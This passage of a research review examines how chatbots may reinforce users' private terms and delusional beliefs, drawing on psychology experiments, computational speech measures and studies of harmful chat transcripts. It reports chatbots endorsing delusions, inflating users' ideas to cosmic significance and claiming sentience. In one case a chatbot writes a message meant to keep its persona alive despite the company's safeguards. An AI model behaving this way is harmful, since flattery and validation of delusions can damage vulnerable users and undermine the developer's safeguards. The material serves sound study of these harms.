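A user who tells a chatbot about her day has to choose what to mention and how to put it. In 1978, Higgins and Rholes found that such choices can change what people remember. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes their method. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly. They then described him to someone who had to work out who he was, and who supposedly liked or disliked him.

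People slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. When they tried to recall the original essay, even two weeks later, their memories were biased in the same direction. Those who expected to write a description but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough. People had to put the slanted version into words themselves. Several later studies found the same effect, which psychologists call "saying is believing".

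After participants had described the man, Echterhoff and colleagues then told some that the listener had identified him and others that the listener had failed. Only those told of a success later had biased memories, although everyone had written their description under the same conditions. In another experiment, the bias appeared only when the listener belonged to the participant's own group. Differences in how much participants trusted the listener's judgement of other people statistically accounted for this.

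Echterhoff and colleagues explain these results by "shared reality", the sense that a view is reliable because another person shares it. Pinelli et al. (2022) found support for this in people who described someone to more than one audience, since their memories shifted only towards the view of an audience that had identified the person correctly. *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* found that people slanted their descriptions only for a listener they considered a desirable partner.

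A chatbot could fit these conditions well, because it is usually agreeable and nearly always replies as if it has understood. Suppose it has responded warmly to the idea of threading, and the user tells it about a dull Tuesday when she ran into a neighbour. She may leave out the hours when nothing happened and describe the meeting as a thread. If the saying-is-believing effect applies, she will later remember the day as more remarkable than it was, and her memories will seem to be independent evidence for the idea.

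Two differences make this less certain. The listener in the experiments had an opinion before the participant wrote anything, while the chatbot takes its first view of threading from her, so it can act like such a listener only from its first reply onwards. The experiments also measured memory, which can change without a change of opinion. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a study by Todorov in which some participants were explicitly told to suit the audience. Their memories became biased, but their impressions of the person did not.

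An older experiment is a closer match for opinions. Muzafer Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a completely dark room, where such a light seems to move. People who estimated the movement together soon agreed on a figure, and different groups settled on different figures. They kept to their group's figure when they later made estimates alone. Unlike players in the maze game, who could step onto a square to check, they had no way to test their figure. The user also has no way to find out whether a coincidence was really a thread.

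### Meeting the claim again

People rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of the effect from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. The usual explanation is that people take in a familiar statement more easily and mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth.

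Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, used a simulation and an experiment to test whether repetition also makes far-fetched claims more believable. Repetition raised belief in all kinds of statement. The rise looked largest for ambiguous ones, but Fazio and colleagues conclude that the underlying effect is equally strong for implausible ones. The rise may look smaller for implausible statements because their ratings start near the bottom of the scale.

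Most of this research tests trivia statements repeated word for word within a single session. A chatbot seldom repeats a whole sentence, and the word "threading" on its own cannot be true or false. The effect should therefore apply most clearly to claims that the chatbot makes more than once, such as the claim that threading picks up before big decisions. The trivia experiments do not show whether a familiar word also makes a new sentence containing it seem truer.

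Fluency is also hard to reconcile with Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that replacing plain words with jargon made explanations harder to understand, even when it made them more satisfying. A new term cannot feel strange enough to hide an answer and easy enough to feel true at the same time, but it could do one after the other. In the first few days, "threading" might appeal to the user as a technical-sounding solution, and by the third week as something she has always known. That sequence is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking people about an invented term every few days.

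### Being mirrored

For *Mimicry for Money* (2003), Rick van Baaren and colleagues had a waitress in a Dutch restaurant repeat some customers' orders word for word. Those customers left larger tips. Repeating an order confirms to the customer that the right food is coming. A chatbot's repetition of "threading" shows only that the word was in the context, though it looks like the same kind of confirmation.

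*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which thirty people each talked for 15 to 20 minutes with a voice agent, which in some cases matched their conversational style. Matching increased trust among people with a considerate, reserved style of talking, but not among those with a more involved and talkative style.

Of the six ways, only this one has been tested directly with an artificial partner, and the test was small. It combined wording with features of the voice, so it cannot show the effect of repeated words alone. It also covered only one conversation and no private terms. Even if mirroring does raise trust, a trusted partner can use that trust to disagree. The danger comes from the link between trust and memory, since people's recollections followed their own slanted descriptions more closely when they trusted the listener.

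### Counting an echo as evidence

A user could also be misled by applying a reasonable rule to the wrong case. A claim is more likely to be true when several people report it independently. If the user counts each appearance of "threading" in the chatbot's replies as a separate report, then by this rule she should become more confident each time. But the appearances aren't independent, because the chatbot got the word from her.

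The size of the mistake depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reply if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose a friend who has never heard of threading would report the same experience 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 3. The listener updates the belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio, so the friend's report triples the odds that threading is real.

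The user initially thinks there is a 20% chance that threading is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. One report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The table continues the calculation for a user who gives every echo as much weight as a report from such a friend.

| Echoes | Odds at a ratio of 3 | Her confidence | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
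| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% | 20% |

The values in the last column don't change because a pure echo has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the chatbot would repeat her word just as often whether or not threading was real, its reply gives her no evidence either way.

A chatbot's agreement can still be weak evidence. If it agrees with a sound idea 90% of the time and an unsound one 75% of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The first agreement would justify raising her confidence from 20% to about 23%. Later agreements in the same chat should add less, because the model is continuing a text in which it has already agreed. Brooks got a more independent answer from Gemini by asking in a new chat.

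The mistake is easier to make when the chatbot elaborates. If it only said "threading", she could recognise that it was repeating her. But "your threading pattern picks up before big decisions" contains words she never wrote, which gives her some reason to think they came from somewhere else. The model did add those words, but it added them to her own account.

The ratio of 3 is invented, and experiments would have to measure how much weight users give to an echo. The illusory truth studies suggest that they often give it some, since the second showing of a trivia statement is also a pure echo and still raises belief. An explanation should affect the two causes differently. A user who has miscounted her sources should become less confident when she learns that the chatbot got the word from her, but if the word merely feels familiar, the explanation will not change that.

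It is also unlikely that anyone gives every echo full weight. At a ratio of 3, fifteen echoes would raise an idea's probability from one in a million to 93%. If Brooks had counted each of ChatGPT's reassurances as an independent opinion, he would soon have had no reason to keep asking for reality checks.

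## What computer measures of psychotic speech can and cannot detect

Researchers can see the wording in a transcript but cannot see a belief growing. Psychiatric researchers have spent about two decades trying to detect disordered thought from wording alone, but they designed most of their measures for disorganised speech. Those measures may miss a user who describes threading in organised sentences.

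### Measuring how well sentences connect

Most measures of semantic coherence start by turning words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like map coordinates. Words that occur in similar texts get similar coordinates, so "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to "pencil". A sentence's vector can simply be the average of its words' vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, u and v, then shows how closely two sentences are related:

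cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

This invented example uses vectors with two coordinates, though real ones have hundreds. A speaker says "My sister phoned last night" (4, 3), then "She has a new job" (3, 4), then "Copper melts slowly" (−4, 3). Each vector has a length of 5. The first two sentences score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the last two score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. The average is 0.48. The minimum, 0, marks the point where the speaker jumped to copper.

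Brita Elvevåg and colleagues pioneered this approach in schizophrenia research in 2007. They found lower coherence in patients' speech, and the scores agreed with clinicians' ratings. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (2015), Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues tested a similar measure on chapters from six classic books, including *Pride and Prejudice*. The coherence score fell as they moved more sentences out of place.

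### Predicting who will become ill

Bedi and colleagues then used the measure on interviews with 34 young people in New York who had mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Five developed psychosis within two and a half years. A computer program separated these five perfectly from the other 29, using each person's minimum coherence, longest phrase and use of words such as "which". Clinical ratings were 79% accurate.

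Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, trained a new program on 59 at-risk people in Los Angeles and tested it on the New York group. They also tested whether it could distinguish patients with recent psychosis from healthy people. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

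| Test | People | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, New York | 5 became ill, 29 did not | 100% | 85% |
| Corcoran and colleagues, Los Angeles | 19 became ill, 40 did not | 83% | 68% |
| Los Angeles program, New York group | 5 became ill, 29 did not | 79% | 85% |
| Patients and healthy people | 16 patients, 21 healthy | 72% | 57% |

In the third test, the program identified three of the five people who became ill, but it also wrongly flagged five who did not. This made it less accurate than a guess that nobody would become ill, although such a guess would be useless to a clinic.

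Corcoran and colleagues measured coherence differently at the two sites. Participants in New York talked freely, in stretches of well over 100 words. Those in Los Angeles retold a story and answered questions about it, usually in fewer than 20 words at a time. This left too few sentences to compare, so the researchers compared words five to eight places apart instead.

The evidence on prediction has grown little since then. A 2026 review, *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, lists only three studies that specifically tested whether language predicts psychosis. Two are the studies above, which share the New York participants. The third, *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* (Rezaii, Walker and Wolff, 2019), had 40 participants. It combined a measure of how many ideas a sentence contains with a count of talk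 about voices and sounds, and its accuracy was 90%, according to the review. Unlike coherence, this count depends on what people talk about rather than how they connect it.

### Graphs, surprisal and odd words

A speech graph shows how often a speaker returns to the same words. Each distinct word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to the next. In "I walked, I found, I hugged", the arrows keep returning to "I".

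For *Speech Graphs Provide a Quantitative Measure of Thought Disorder in Psychosis* (2012), Mota, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 24 people in Brazil to describe a recent dream. Eight had schizophrenia, eight were manic and eight had no diagnosis. The manic speakers branched off and came back to the same points more often, while the speakers with schizophrenia tended to mention each thing once. A program using graphs of their speech told the two groups of patients apart with a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 93.7%, compared with 62.5% for both when it used standard symptom scales. With only 16 patients, 93.8% corresponds to about one mistake.

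The manic speakers also talked far more, which gave them more chances to repeat a word. Mota and colleagues therefore divided each measure by the number of words. Several differences disappeared, but the manic speakers still repeated the same links between words more often.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | earlier words)

A language model estimates the probability of each word, and less probable words have higher surprisal. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Speech that keeps changing direction should have high surprisal.

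Premananth and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia*, used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in 140 interviews with 39 people. The average per sentence was 50.98 for people with schizophrenia and 50.45 for healthy people. Coherence scores were almost identical too, at 0.27 and 0.28. They note that the patients had mostly mild or moderate symptoms. They found higher surprisal in people with more severe symptoms, but they added up the surprisal of all the words in a sentence, so a long sentence scores higher than a short one even if every word is ordinary.

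Clinicians also listen for unusual words. The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen's widely used rating scale separates neologisms from word approximations, which include old words used in new and unconventional ways. A computer can find candidate neologisms by checking each word against a dictionary, though it will also flag typing errors, brand names and slang. Old words used in new ways are harder to find because they are in the dictionary. A dictionary check would flag Allan Brooks's "chronoarithmics" but miss "threading".

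### What larger comparisons found

Few researchers had tested whether coherence scores match readers' judgements of coherence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared 131 computer measures with human ratings of 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts. Only six measures tracked the ratings consistently in all three languages, all of them weakly. These six did not include the average similarity of neighbouring words, which much of the field had relied on.

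He and colleagues show that a scrambled sentence can score higher than the original for the similarity of neighbouring words. "A fox jumped over the tree" scores 0.160, while "fox tree jumped over the a" scores 0.194 because the scrambling happens to put related words side by side. The earlier test on classic novels shuffled whole sentences but left each one intact, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

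The most consistent measure was perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal per word and so doesn't rise just because a sentence is longer. Its strongest correlation with the ratings was only −0.36, in English.

He and colleagues also had experts rate picture descriptions by 94 English speakers. The experts rated people in a first episode of psychosis as clearly less coherent than healthy people, and people with long-standing schizophrenia as somewhat less coherent. They detected a difference that many of the computer measures miss, though the three initial raters agreed with each other only moderately.

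Three other influences make these scores hard to interpret:

- **Length.** People with schizophrenia often say less, and short answers leave less text to compare.
- **Medication.** *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis* notes that antipsychotic drugs are also associated with differences in how much people say. In He and colleagues' sample, most first-episode patients had taken such drugs for less than two weeks in their lives, so a comparison with long-term patients may partly reflect treatment.
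- **Language.** One measure of similarity between neighbouring words rose with rated coherence in English and fell with it in Chinese.

Linking words can also mislead a computer, because they can make a text look well connected when its meaning is not. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient who connects sentences with "when", "then" and "therefore", although the argument makes little sense.

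### How people with schizophrenia align with a partner

All of these measures analyse one person's speech in isolation, but a private term develops between two parties. In *We both say tomato* (Sharpe, Schoot and colleagues, 2022), 32 people with schizophrenia, 32 with bipolar disorder and 31 with neither condition took turns naming pictures with an experimenter. Some pictures had a common name and a less common one, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". If the experimenter said "bunny", participants used the same word about half the time when the picture came up again. All three groups adopted the experimenter's words to a similar degree.

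The people with schizophrenia did worse on a separate test of understanding lies and sarcasm. They also sped up more when they had just heard a picture's name. Sharpe and colleagues argue that stronger automatic priming made up for weaker perspective-taking. If so, a person can pick up a partner's word without paying much attention to what the partner means by it.

Results from open conversation are different. *Computational Linguistic Alignment in Psychosis from Naturalistic Clinical Interviews* (2026) compared interviews of 109 patients with psychotic disorders to interviews of 60 healthy people. The patients' vocabulary was less similar to the interviewer's than the healthy people's was, and the two speakers' turns were less closely coordinated in meaning. The differences were moderate and still present a year later. The interviewers' speech was also slightly less coherent when they talked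 to patients.

The two results are compatible because repeating "bunny" requires remembering one recently heard word, whereas following an interview requires keeping track of a topic. The subject of the interview may also matter, since a patient and a healthy volunteer have different things to discuss.

*Referential communication in people with recent-onset schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* describes an older tangram experiment in which healthy people switched from "a mountain" to "the mountain" when a figure came up again. People with schizophrenia more often kept saying "a mountain", as if the figure were new. They could reuse a name without marking it as one the pair already shared.

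In *Quirky conversations*, Howes and Lavelle (2023) studied three-way conversations in which one person had schizophrenia and the other two did not know it. Pauses between turns were longer in these groups, especially when one of those two spoke after the other. A speaker could take such hesitation as a sign that something has gone wrong. A chatbot normally replies in fluent prose however confusing the user's message was, so the user may lose that signal.

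### Why these tools fit chatbot cases poorly

The reported chatbot cases mostly involve delusions without disorganised speech. Researchers at King's College London examined 17 cases from media reports, and the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that the cases showed clear delusional beliefs but no disordered thought. In schizophrenia, He and colleagues found that patients with stronger delusions also tended to be rated less coherent. But a coherence score is a poor test for someone who has delusions and still speaks coherently.

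The woman in the "threading" example might write: "Strong threads come from people I haven't seen in years. Loose threads come from strangers. Last week I only had loose threads." A measure of similarity between sentences would probably give this a high score, because each sentence repeats words from the one before. Talk about a private system could therefore score as more coherent than ordinary chat, which changes topic more often. A speech graph would show that she often returns to the word "threads", but it would show the same pattern for someone talking about sewing.

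These measures are also poorly suited to chats for practical reasons. Premananth and Espy-Wilson needed at least three sentences per answer to score coherence, and many chat messages have only one. Users can correct a message before sending it or paste in text that the chatbot wrote. A sudden change of topic may make sense as an answer to the chatbot's last question.

A subtler problem with surprisal is that it can fall as a private term becomes established in a chat. A scoring model that reads only "I turned down the flat because of threading" will give the last word a very low probability. If the model has read the whole chat, where the word has appeared dozens of times, it will give the word a high probability because it has learned the term in the same way the chatbot did.

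### A proposed measure of privateness

Researchers could turn this problem into a measurement. The following method is a proposal, not an established test. They would score each word twice with the same model, once with only its own sentence as context and once with the whole preceding conversation as well. The difference would show how much the word depends on that conversation:

gap(w) = surprisal(w | sentence alone) − surprisal(w | conversation and sentence)

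With invented probabilities, the results for "I turned down the flat because of …" might look like this:

| Next word | Sentence alone | With the conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | 1 in 32 (5 bits) | −1 bit |
| threading | 1 in 65,536 (16 bits) | 1 in 4 (2 bits) | 14 bits |
| Rosa | 1 in 16,384 (14 bits) | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | 10 bits |

"Noise" is a common reason for turning down a flat, so a reader doesn't need the chat to understand it. "Threading" makes sense as a reason only to someone who has read the chat. The method has a weakness with names such as "Rosa". If the user has often mentioned her aunt Rosa, the name will also have a large gap, even though there is nothing odd about it. Researchers would have to remove names first.

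Researchers would also have to allow for the topic, because any conversation about coincidences makes the word "coincidence" more likely. As in Wang and colleagues' comparison with strangers, they could replace the user's conversation with another person's conversation about coincidences and score each word again. "Coincidence" should be about equally predictable in both conversations, but "threading" should be predictable only in the user's.

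A large gap would mainly show that the word had caught on, not that it had a settled meaning. Models readily copy a word they have recently read, so even a nonsense word would become predictable after enough repetition. To measure meaning, researchers could score the words that follow the term. If the user and chatbot have developed a rule that threading gets stronger before decisions, the conversation should make "decisions" more likely in a new sentence beginning "Threading always gets stronger before". Tracking this second gap over several weeks might show whether they were elaborating the term's meaning.

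A paper by He and colleagues describes a study by Sharpe and others that compared shorter and longer contexts. A wider context improved a model's predictions less for patients with disorganised speech than for other people. It should improve them more for a speaker with a well-developed private system of ideas, because the earlier conversation explains that system. If so, the same comparison could help to distinguish disorganised speakers from well-organised ones whose ideas are hard for outsiders to follow.

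Researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the Brooks case became public. "Chronoarithmics" appeared in news reports in 2025, so a model trained after that may already associate the word with Brooks. "The Spiral" might have a small gap for a similar reason, even if a user felt that she and her chatbot had discovered it together.

Researchers could check the measure by asking two groups of strangers to explain what a term means. One group would read only isolated sentences containing the term, while the other would read the conversation first. If the measure works, the terms with the largest gaps should be the ones that only the second group can explain. A couple's pet names would also pass this test, since the measure detects private meaning, not harm or belief.

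### DelusionScore

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, instead scored what users wrote about. To build a measure called DelusionScore, they collected 1,500 Reddit posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and 1,500 from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics. They trained a program to distinguish the two sets using the posts' vectors. The program gives any text a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the text belongs with the first set.

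The program sorted new posts with a balanced accuracy of 93%. Its scores matched hand ratings by two of the researchers 76% of the time. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because it is easy to tell a post about hearing voices from one about preheating an oven.

Some of the forums also concern experiences that are not delusions. People with depersonalisation often know their feeling of unreality is only a feeling, and people who daydream excessively usually know they are daydreaming. The score may partly detect these topics. In the published examples, which Shimgekar and colleagues paraphrased, a remark about someone's "fat paycheck" scores 0.45, and a message about an imagined café that "already exists somewhere, waiting for me" scores 0.41.

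Shimgekar and colleagues then simulated users by giving GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five posts by a real Reddit user and telling it to reply in that person's style. Each simulated user talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with one of two small open models. Some of the simulated users were based on people who had posted at least 100 times in the first set of forums. The researchers compared these with users who had no mental health posts but were similar in other ways, such as writing style and number of posts.

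The table shows how quickly DelusionScore changed. The last column repeats the analysis for the first group without matching it to similar users.

| Chatbot | Prior posts | No such posts | Prior posts, chatbot told the score | Prior posts, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 | −0.001 |
| LLaMA-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 | +0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 | +0.004 |

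Over 17 messages from each side, the length of the published examples, a slope of 0.02 would add up to a large rise, about a third of the scale. But without matching, the rise vanished for GPT-5 and nearly vanished for Qwen. This is odd because the matched analysis kept all 1,166 people with prior posts, so matching should mainly have changed the comparison group.

The café conversation shows both uptake and elaboration. The simulated user names the café "The Belonging Bean", and GPT-5 replies that the name "feels inevitable". Later the user says that the café feels remembered, not imagined, and GPT-5 agrees that it sounds like memory. DelusionScore detects these later claims about reality, reaching 0.90 by the end, but it does not detect the introduction of the name. The message that introduces it scores 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.45 of the message before it.

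### Telling the chatbot the score

In a further test, the researchers put the score of the user's latest message into the chatbot's instructions and told it to respond accordingly. The scores fell over the conversation instead of rising. This time, when the simulated user mentioned naming the café, the chatbot answered, "Giving something a name can make the idea feel more concrete," and added that the name did not mean the place existed.

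The number may have had little to do with this, because the instructions also contained the phrase "delusion score", which could make a model more cautious whatever the number was. Shimgekar and colleagues could have checked by giving the chatbot a random score, or by asking it to be careful with unusual beliefs, with no score. If those instructions worked just as well, a chatbot would not need to estimate its users' mental state, which would avoid some of the privacy problems the researchers raise.

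### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user writes whatever is likely to follow from five old posts and the conversation so far. It has no belief that could become stronger, and its text becomes more mystical or more cautious as the chatbot's does. In the second café conversation, where the chatbot is cautious, it soon concedes that "maybe I was just thinking about it too much". A person with a delusion would be much less likely to give way after a few gentle remarks, because resisting them is part of what makes a belief a delusion.

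The experiment also lacks a control without a chatbot, since both kinds of simulated user that Shimgekar and colleagues compared talked to one. A model that imitates someone from a paranoia forum might drift further into paranoia even if it only wrote one post after another. Researchers could test how much the chatbot contributes by pairing the same simulated users with a partner that only says "go on".

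Shimgekar and colleagues describe their simulations as stress tests and make no clinical claims. In such tests, simulated users let researchers run thousands of risky conversations without endangering anyone and change one feature of the chatbot at a time. But researchers cannot learn from simulated users whether a real person would end the conversation, reconsider the idea the next day, or mention it to a friend who laughs.

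## What transcripts of harmful conversations show

To see how a private vocabulary develops in harmful cases, researchers need transcripts from people whose beliefs went badly wrong, and few are willing to share them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm linked to a chatbot. Some joined through a survey or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred a few. Nine transcripts involve new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine involve discussions of AI sentience. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

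The transcripts contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One user accounts for 31% of the messages, and that user and one other account for nearly half. The percentages below are averages of the participants' individual rates, so these two users do not dominate them. Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o, which also produced most of the personas that Lopez documented. The results may therefore reflect GPT-4o as much as chatbots in general.

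### How a model labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the transcripts and drew up 53 codes, or descriptions of things a chatbot or user might do in a message, which they later cut to 28. For example, one code covers messages in which the chatbot claims to be sentient, and another covers messages in which the user expresses a delusion. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, giving the model the three preceding messages as well. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and the rest required at least 9.

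To check the model's work, three people labelled each of 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority on 436 of them, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Here chance alone would produce 48.9%:

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The kappa was .566, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The people agreed with each other only slightly better, at .613 on a similar measure.

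The model marked 299 messages as matches, but most of the raters agreed on only 183 of these. It missed eight that they had marked. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### The codes closest to vocabulary

The model labelled 36.3% of chatbot messages as containing a reflective summary, which restates what the user has said, often after a phrase such as "it sounds like". It labelled 37.5% as giving the user or their ideas historic, cosmic or spiritual importance, which Moore and colleagues call grand significance.

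Both figures are uncertain. Each code was tested on only 20 messages. The model marked nine as reflective summaries, and the majority of human raters agreed with three of those. It marked 13 for grand significance, and the majority agreed with four. If those proportions held for the whole collection, each behaviour would appear in about 12% of chatbot messages rather than in more than a third. Twenty messages are too few for a reliable correction, though, and Moore and colleagues think the model may have been right and all three raters wrong in one disputed case.

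None of the 28 codes measures uptake of a user's terms. The code for reflective summaries comes closest, but its instructions exclude messages that only repeat a word or short phrase, as well as interpretations that go well beyond what the user said. The code therefore leaves out clear examples of uptake, such as a chatbot replying that threading sounded striking, and of elaboration, such as "your threading pattern picks up before big decisions".

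Another code covers metaphysical themes, and its description lists "recursion", "spiral", "resonance", "lattice" and "emergence" as typical vocabulary. The model found such themes in 41.7% of chatbot messages and 19.3% of user messages. Its agreement with people was high for chatbot messages (a kappa of .886) and moderate for user messages (.528). The difference is consistent with much of this vocabulary coming from the chatbots, but their messages are also longer and so have more room for such themes.

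Moore and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and then told the user that it had grand implications. One user recalled a discussion about whether an AI that cannot feel stillness could be sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The reply gave the user a reason to keep talking about stillness but did not develop the idea.

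In another account, the user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot created a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. Here the name seems to have come from the chatbot. "Stillness" also appeared late in a debate between two Claude models, so it may be a word that chatbots favour.

### Words that keep a persona alive

Six of the 19 transcripts include rituals. One user made up a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that the chatbot was still the same one. This private term is unreliable as a password because a model can repeat any phrase in its context or stored memory, and a model that has never seen the phrase might still respond as if it had.

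Another user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

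In this case the chatbot wrote the first version of the text, the user carried it from chat to chat, and the chatbot then credited the user with it. A count of who used a term first would therefore have to include all of a user's conversations, even deleted ones.

### No comparison with people who stayed well

Moore and colleagues left out transcripts that showed no signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Their study therefore cannot show whether reflective summaries, shared names or rituals are more common in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. They acknowledge that their codes describe these participants and cannot be used to identify delusional chats.

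Reflective summaries are also common outside harmful conversations. In a later study that used the same codes, one of the clearest examples was GPT-5.4's reply to a user who had finished a workout, made lunch and started packing for a cruise. The model enthusiastically repeated this news back, as a friend might.

The way people joined the study probably skewed the sample toward those whose beliefs grew for a long time and then collapsed. Someone who still believes in a cosmic mission has little reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and someone who dropped the idea after two days may not think it worth reporting. The sample also includes people whose stories had already appeared in the press, so it is not fully independent of the published cases.

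### How long each party's messages matter

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's transcripts to study how delusional messages follow one another. By the automatic labels, 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each such message raises the odds that later messages will also endorse a delusion, and this effect fades with every turn.

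| Whose messages affect whose | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half the effect is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's affect the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| The chatbot's affect the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| The user's affect the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| The chatbot's affect the chatbot's own | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an effect of 1.25 multiplies the odds by about 3.5. A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect is almost gone after five turns, while the effect of the chatbot's own message on its later ones keeps about a quarter of its strength. Because the chatbots endorsed delusions so often, these lingering effects added up, and on average a chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

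This fits the idea of narrative debt, in which a chatbot that has accepted a premise becomes less likely to drop it. But Mehta and colleagues tracked labels rather than words, so their data can't distinguish a chatbot that kept using a private term from one that kept defending the same theory in new words. A long-running topic could also produce some of the pattern without any message influencing the next.

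### Replaying old conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, on 589 excerpts from these conversations. The excerpts came from 18 of the users and were up to 20 messages long. The tested model reads the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scores. The researchers then discard that reply. For the next test, the model reads the original conversation up to the user's following message, including the old chatbot's actual reply.

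The tested model therefore never steers the conversation, and it has to continue a text in which another chatbot may already have accepted a strange idea. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective summary | 75.2 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 33.6 |
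| Grand significance | 81.8 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 49.1 |
| Metaphysical themes | 92.6 | 80.6 | 41.1 | 51.8 | 85.3 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 62.3 |

Every model did better than the original chatbots on these measures, but much of the improvement comes from how the test was set up. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when it answered the same messages again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. The researchers had chosen these stretches because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so even the same model would be expected to do better on a second try. The original chats may also have included stored memories and hidden instructions, which the replays lack.

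Comparing the newer models with the replayed GPT-4o is a fairer test of progress. GPT-5.4 did far better than it, Claude Opus 4.7 did considerably better, and Grok 4.20 did worse.

GPT-5.4 also restated users' messages more often than GPT-4o did, while almost never endorsing their delusions. A model can evidently restate what a user says without agreeing with it. However, each behaviour had its own set of conversations, so this comparison is only of averages. The scores for reflective summaries are also among the least reliable.

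### A "vestibule vision"

In one published reply, Grok took up a user's term and elaborated on it. The user had a memory involving a car, realised that the event had not happened, and wondered whether the memory had been "implanted as a vestibule vision outside of reality". Grok agreed that it was a vestibule vision and described it as "a lovingly crafted energetic implant" placed "at the threshold between dimensions".

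The user had only been wondering, but Grok answered as if the term named a known kind of event. It turned the user's "implanted" into a noun, and it turned "vestibule", an entrance hall, into a threshold between dimensions. It also said someone had made the vision with care. The term let Grok explain away a good reason the user had found to doubt the memory.

Grok had no history with this user, so it needed only the text in its context to do this. The published excerpt does not show whether the user or the original chatbot came up with "vestibule vision". The reply is also an extreme case, since the judge gave it the highest possible score.

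Moore and colleagues have released these histories under a data use agreement, so other researchers could look for private terms in them. But 20 messages are too few to follow a term for weeks. The software that removes personal details could also easily erase a name that a user had coined for a chatbot persona, because it replaces anything that looks like a name with an invented one. In one message, a family is about to leave on "a Angela Crane cruise", where the invented name presumably replaced a company's.

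### What more context does

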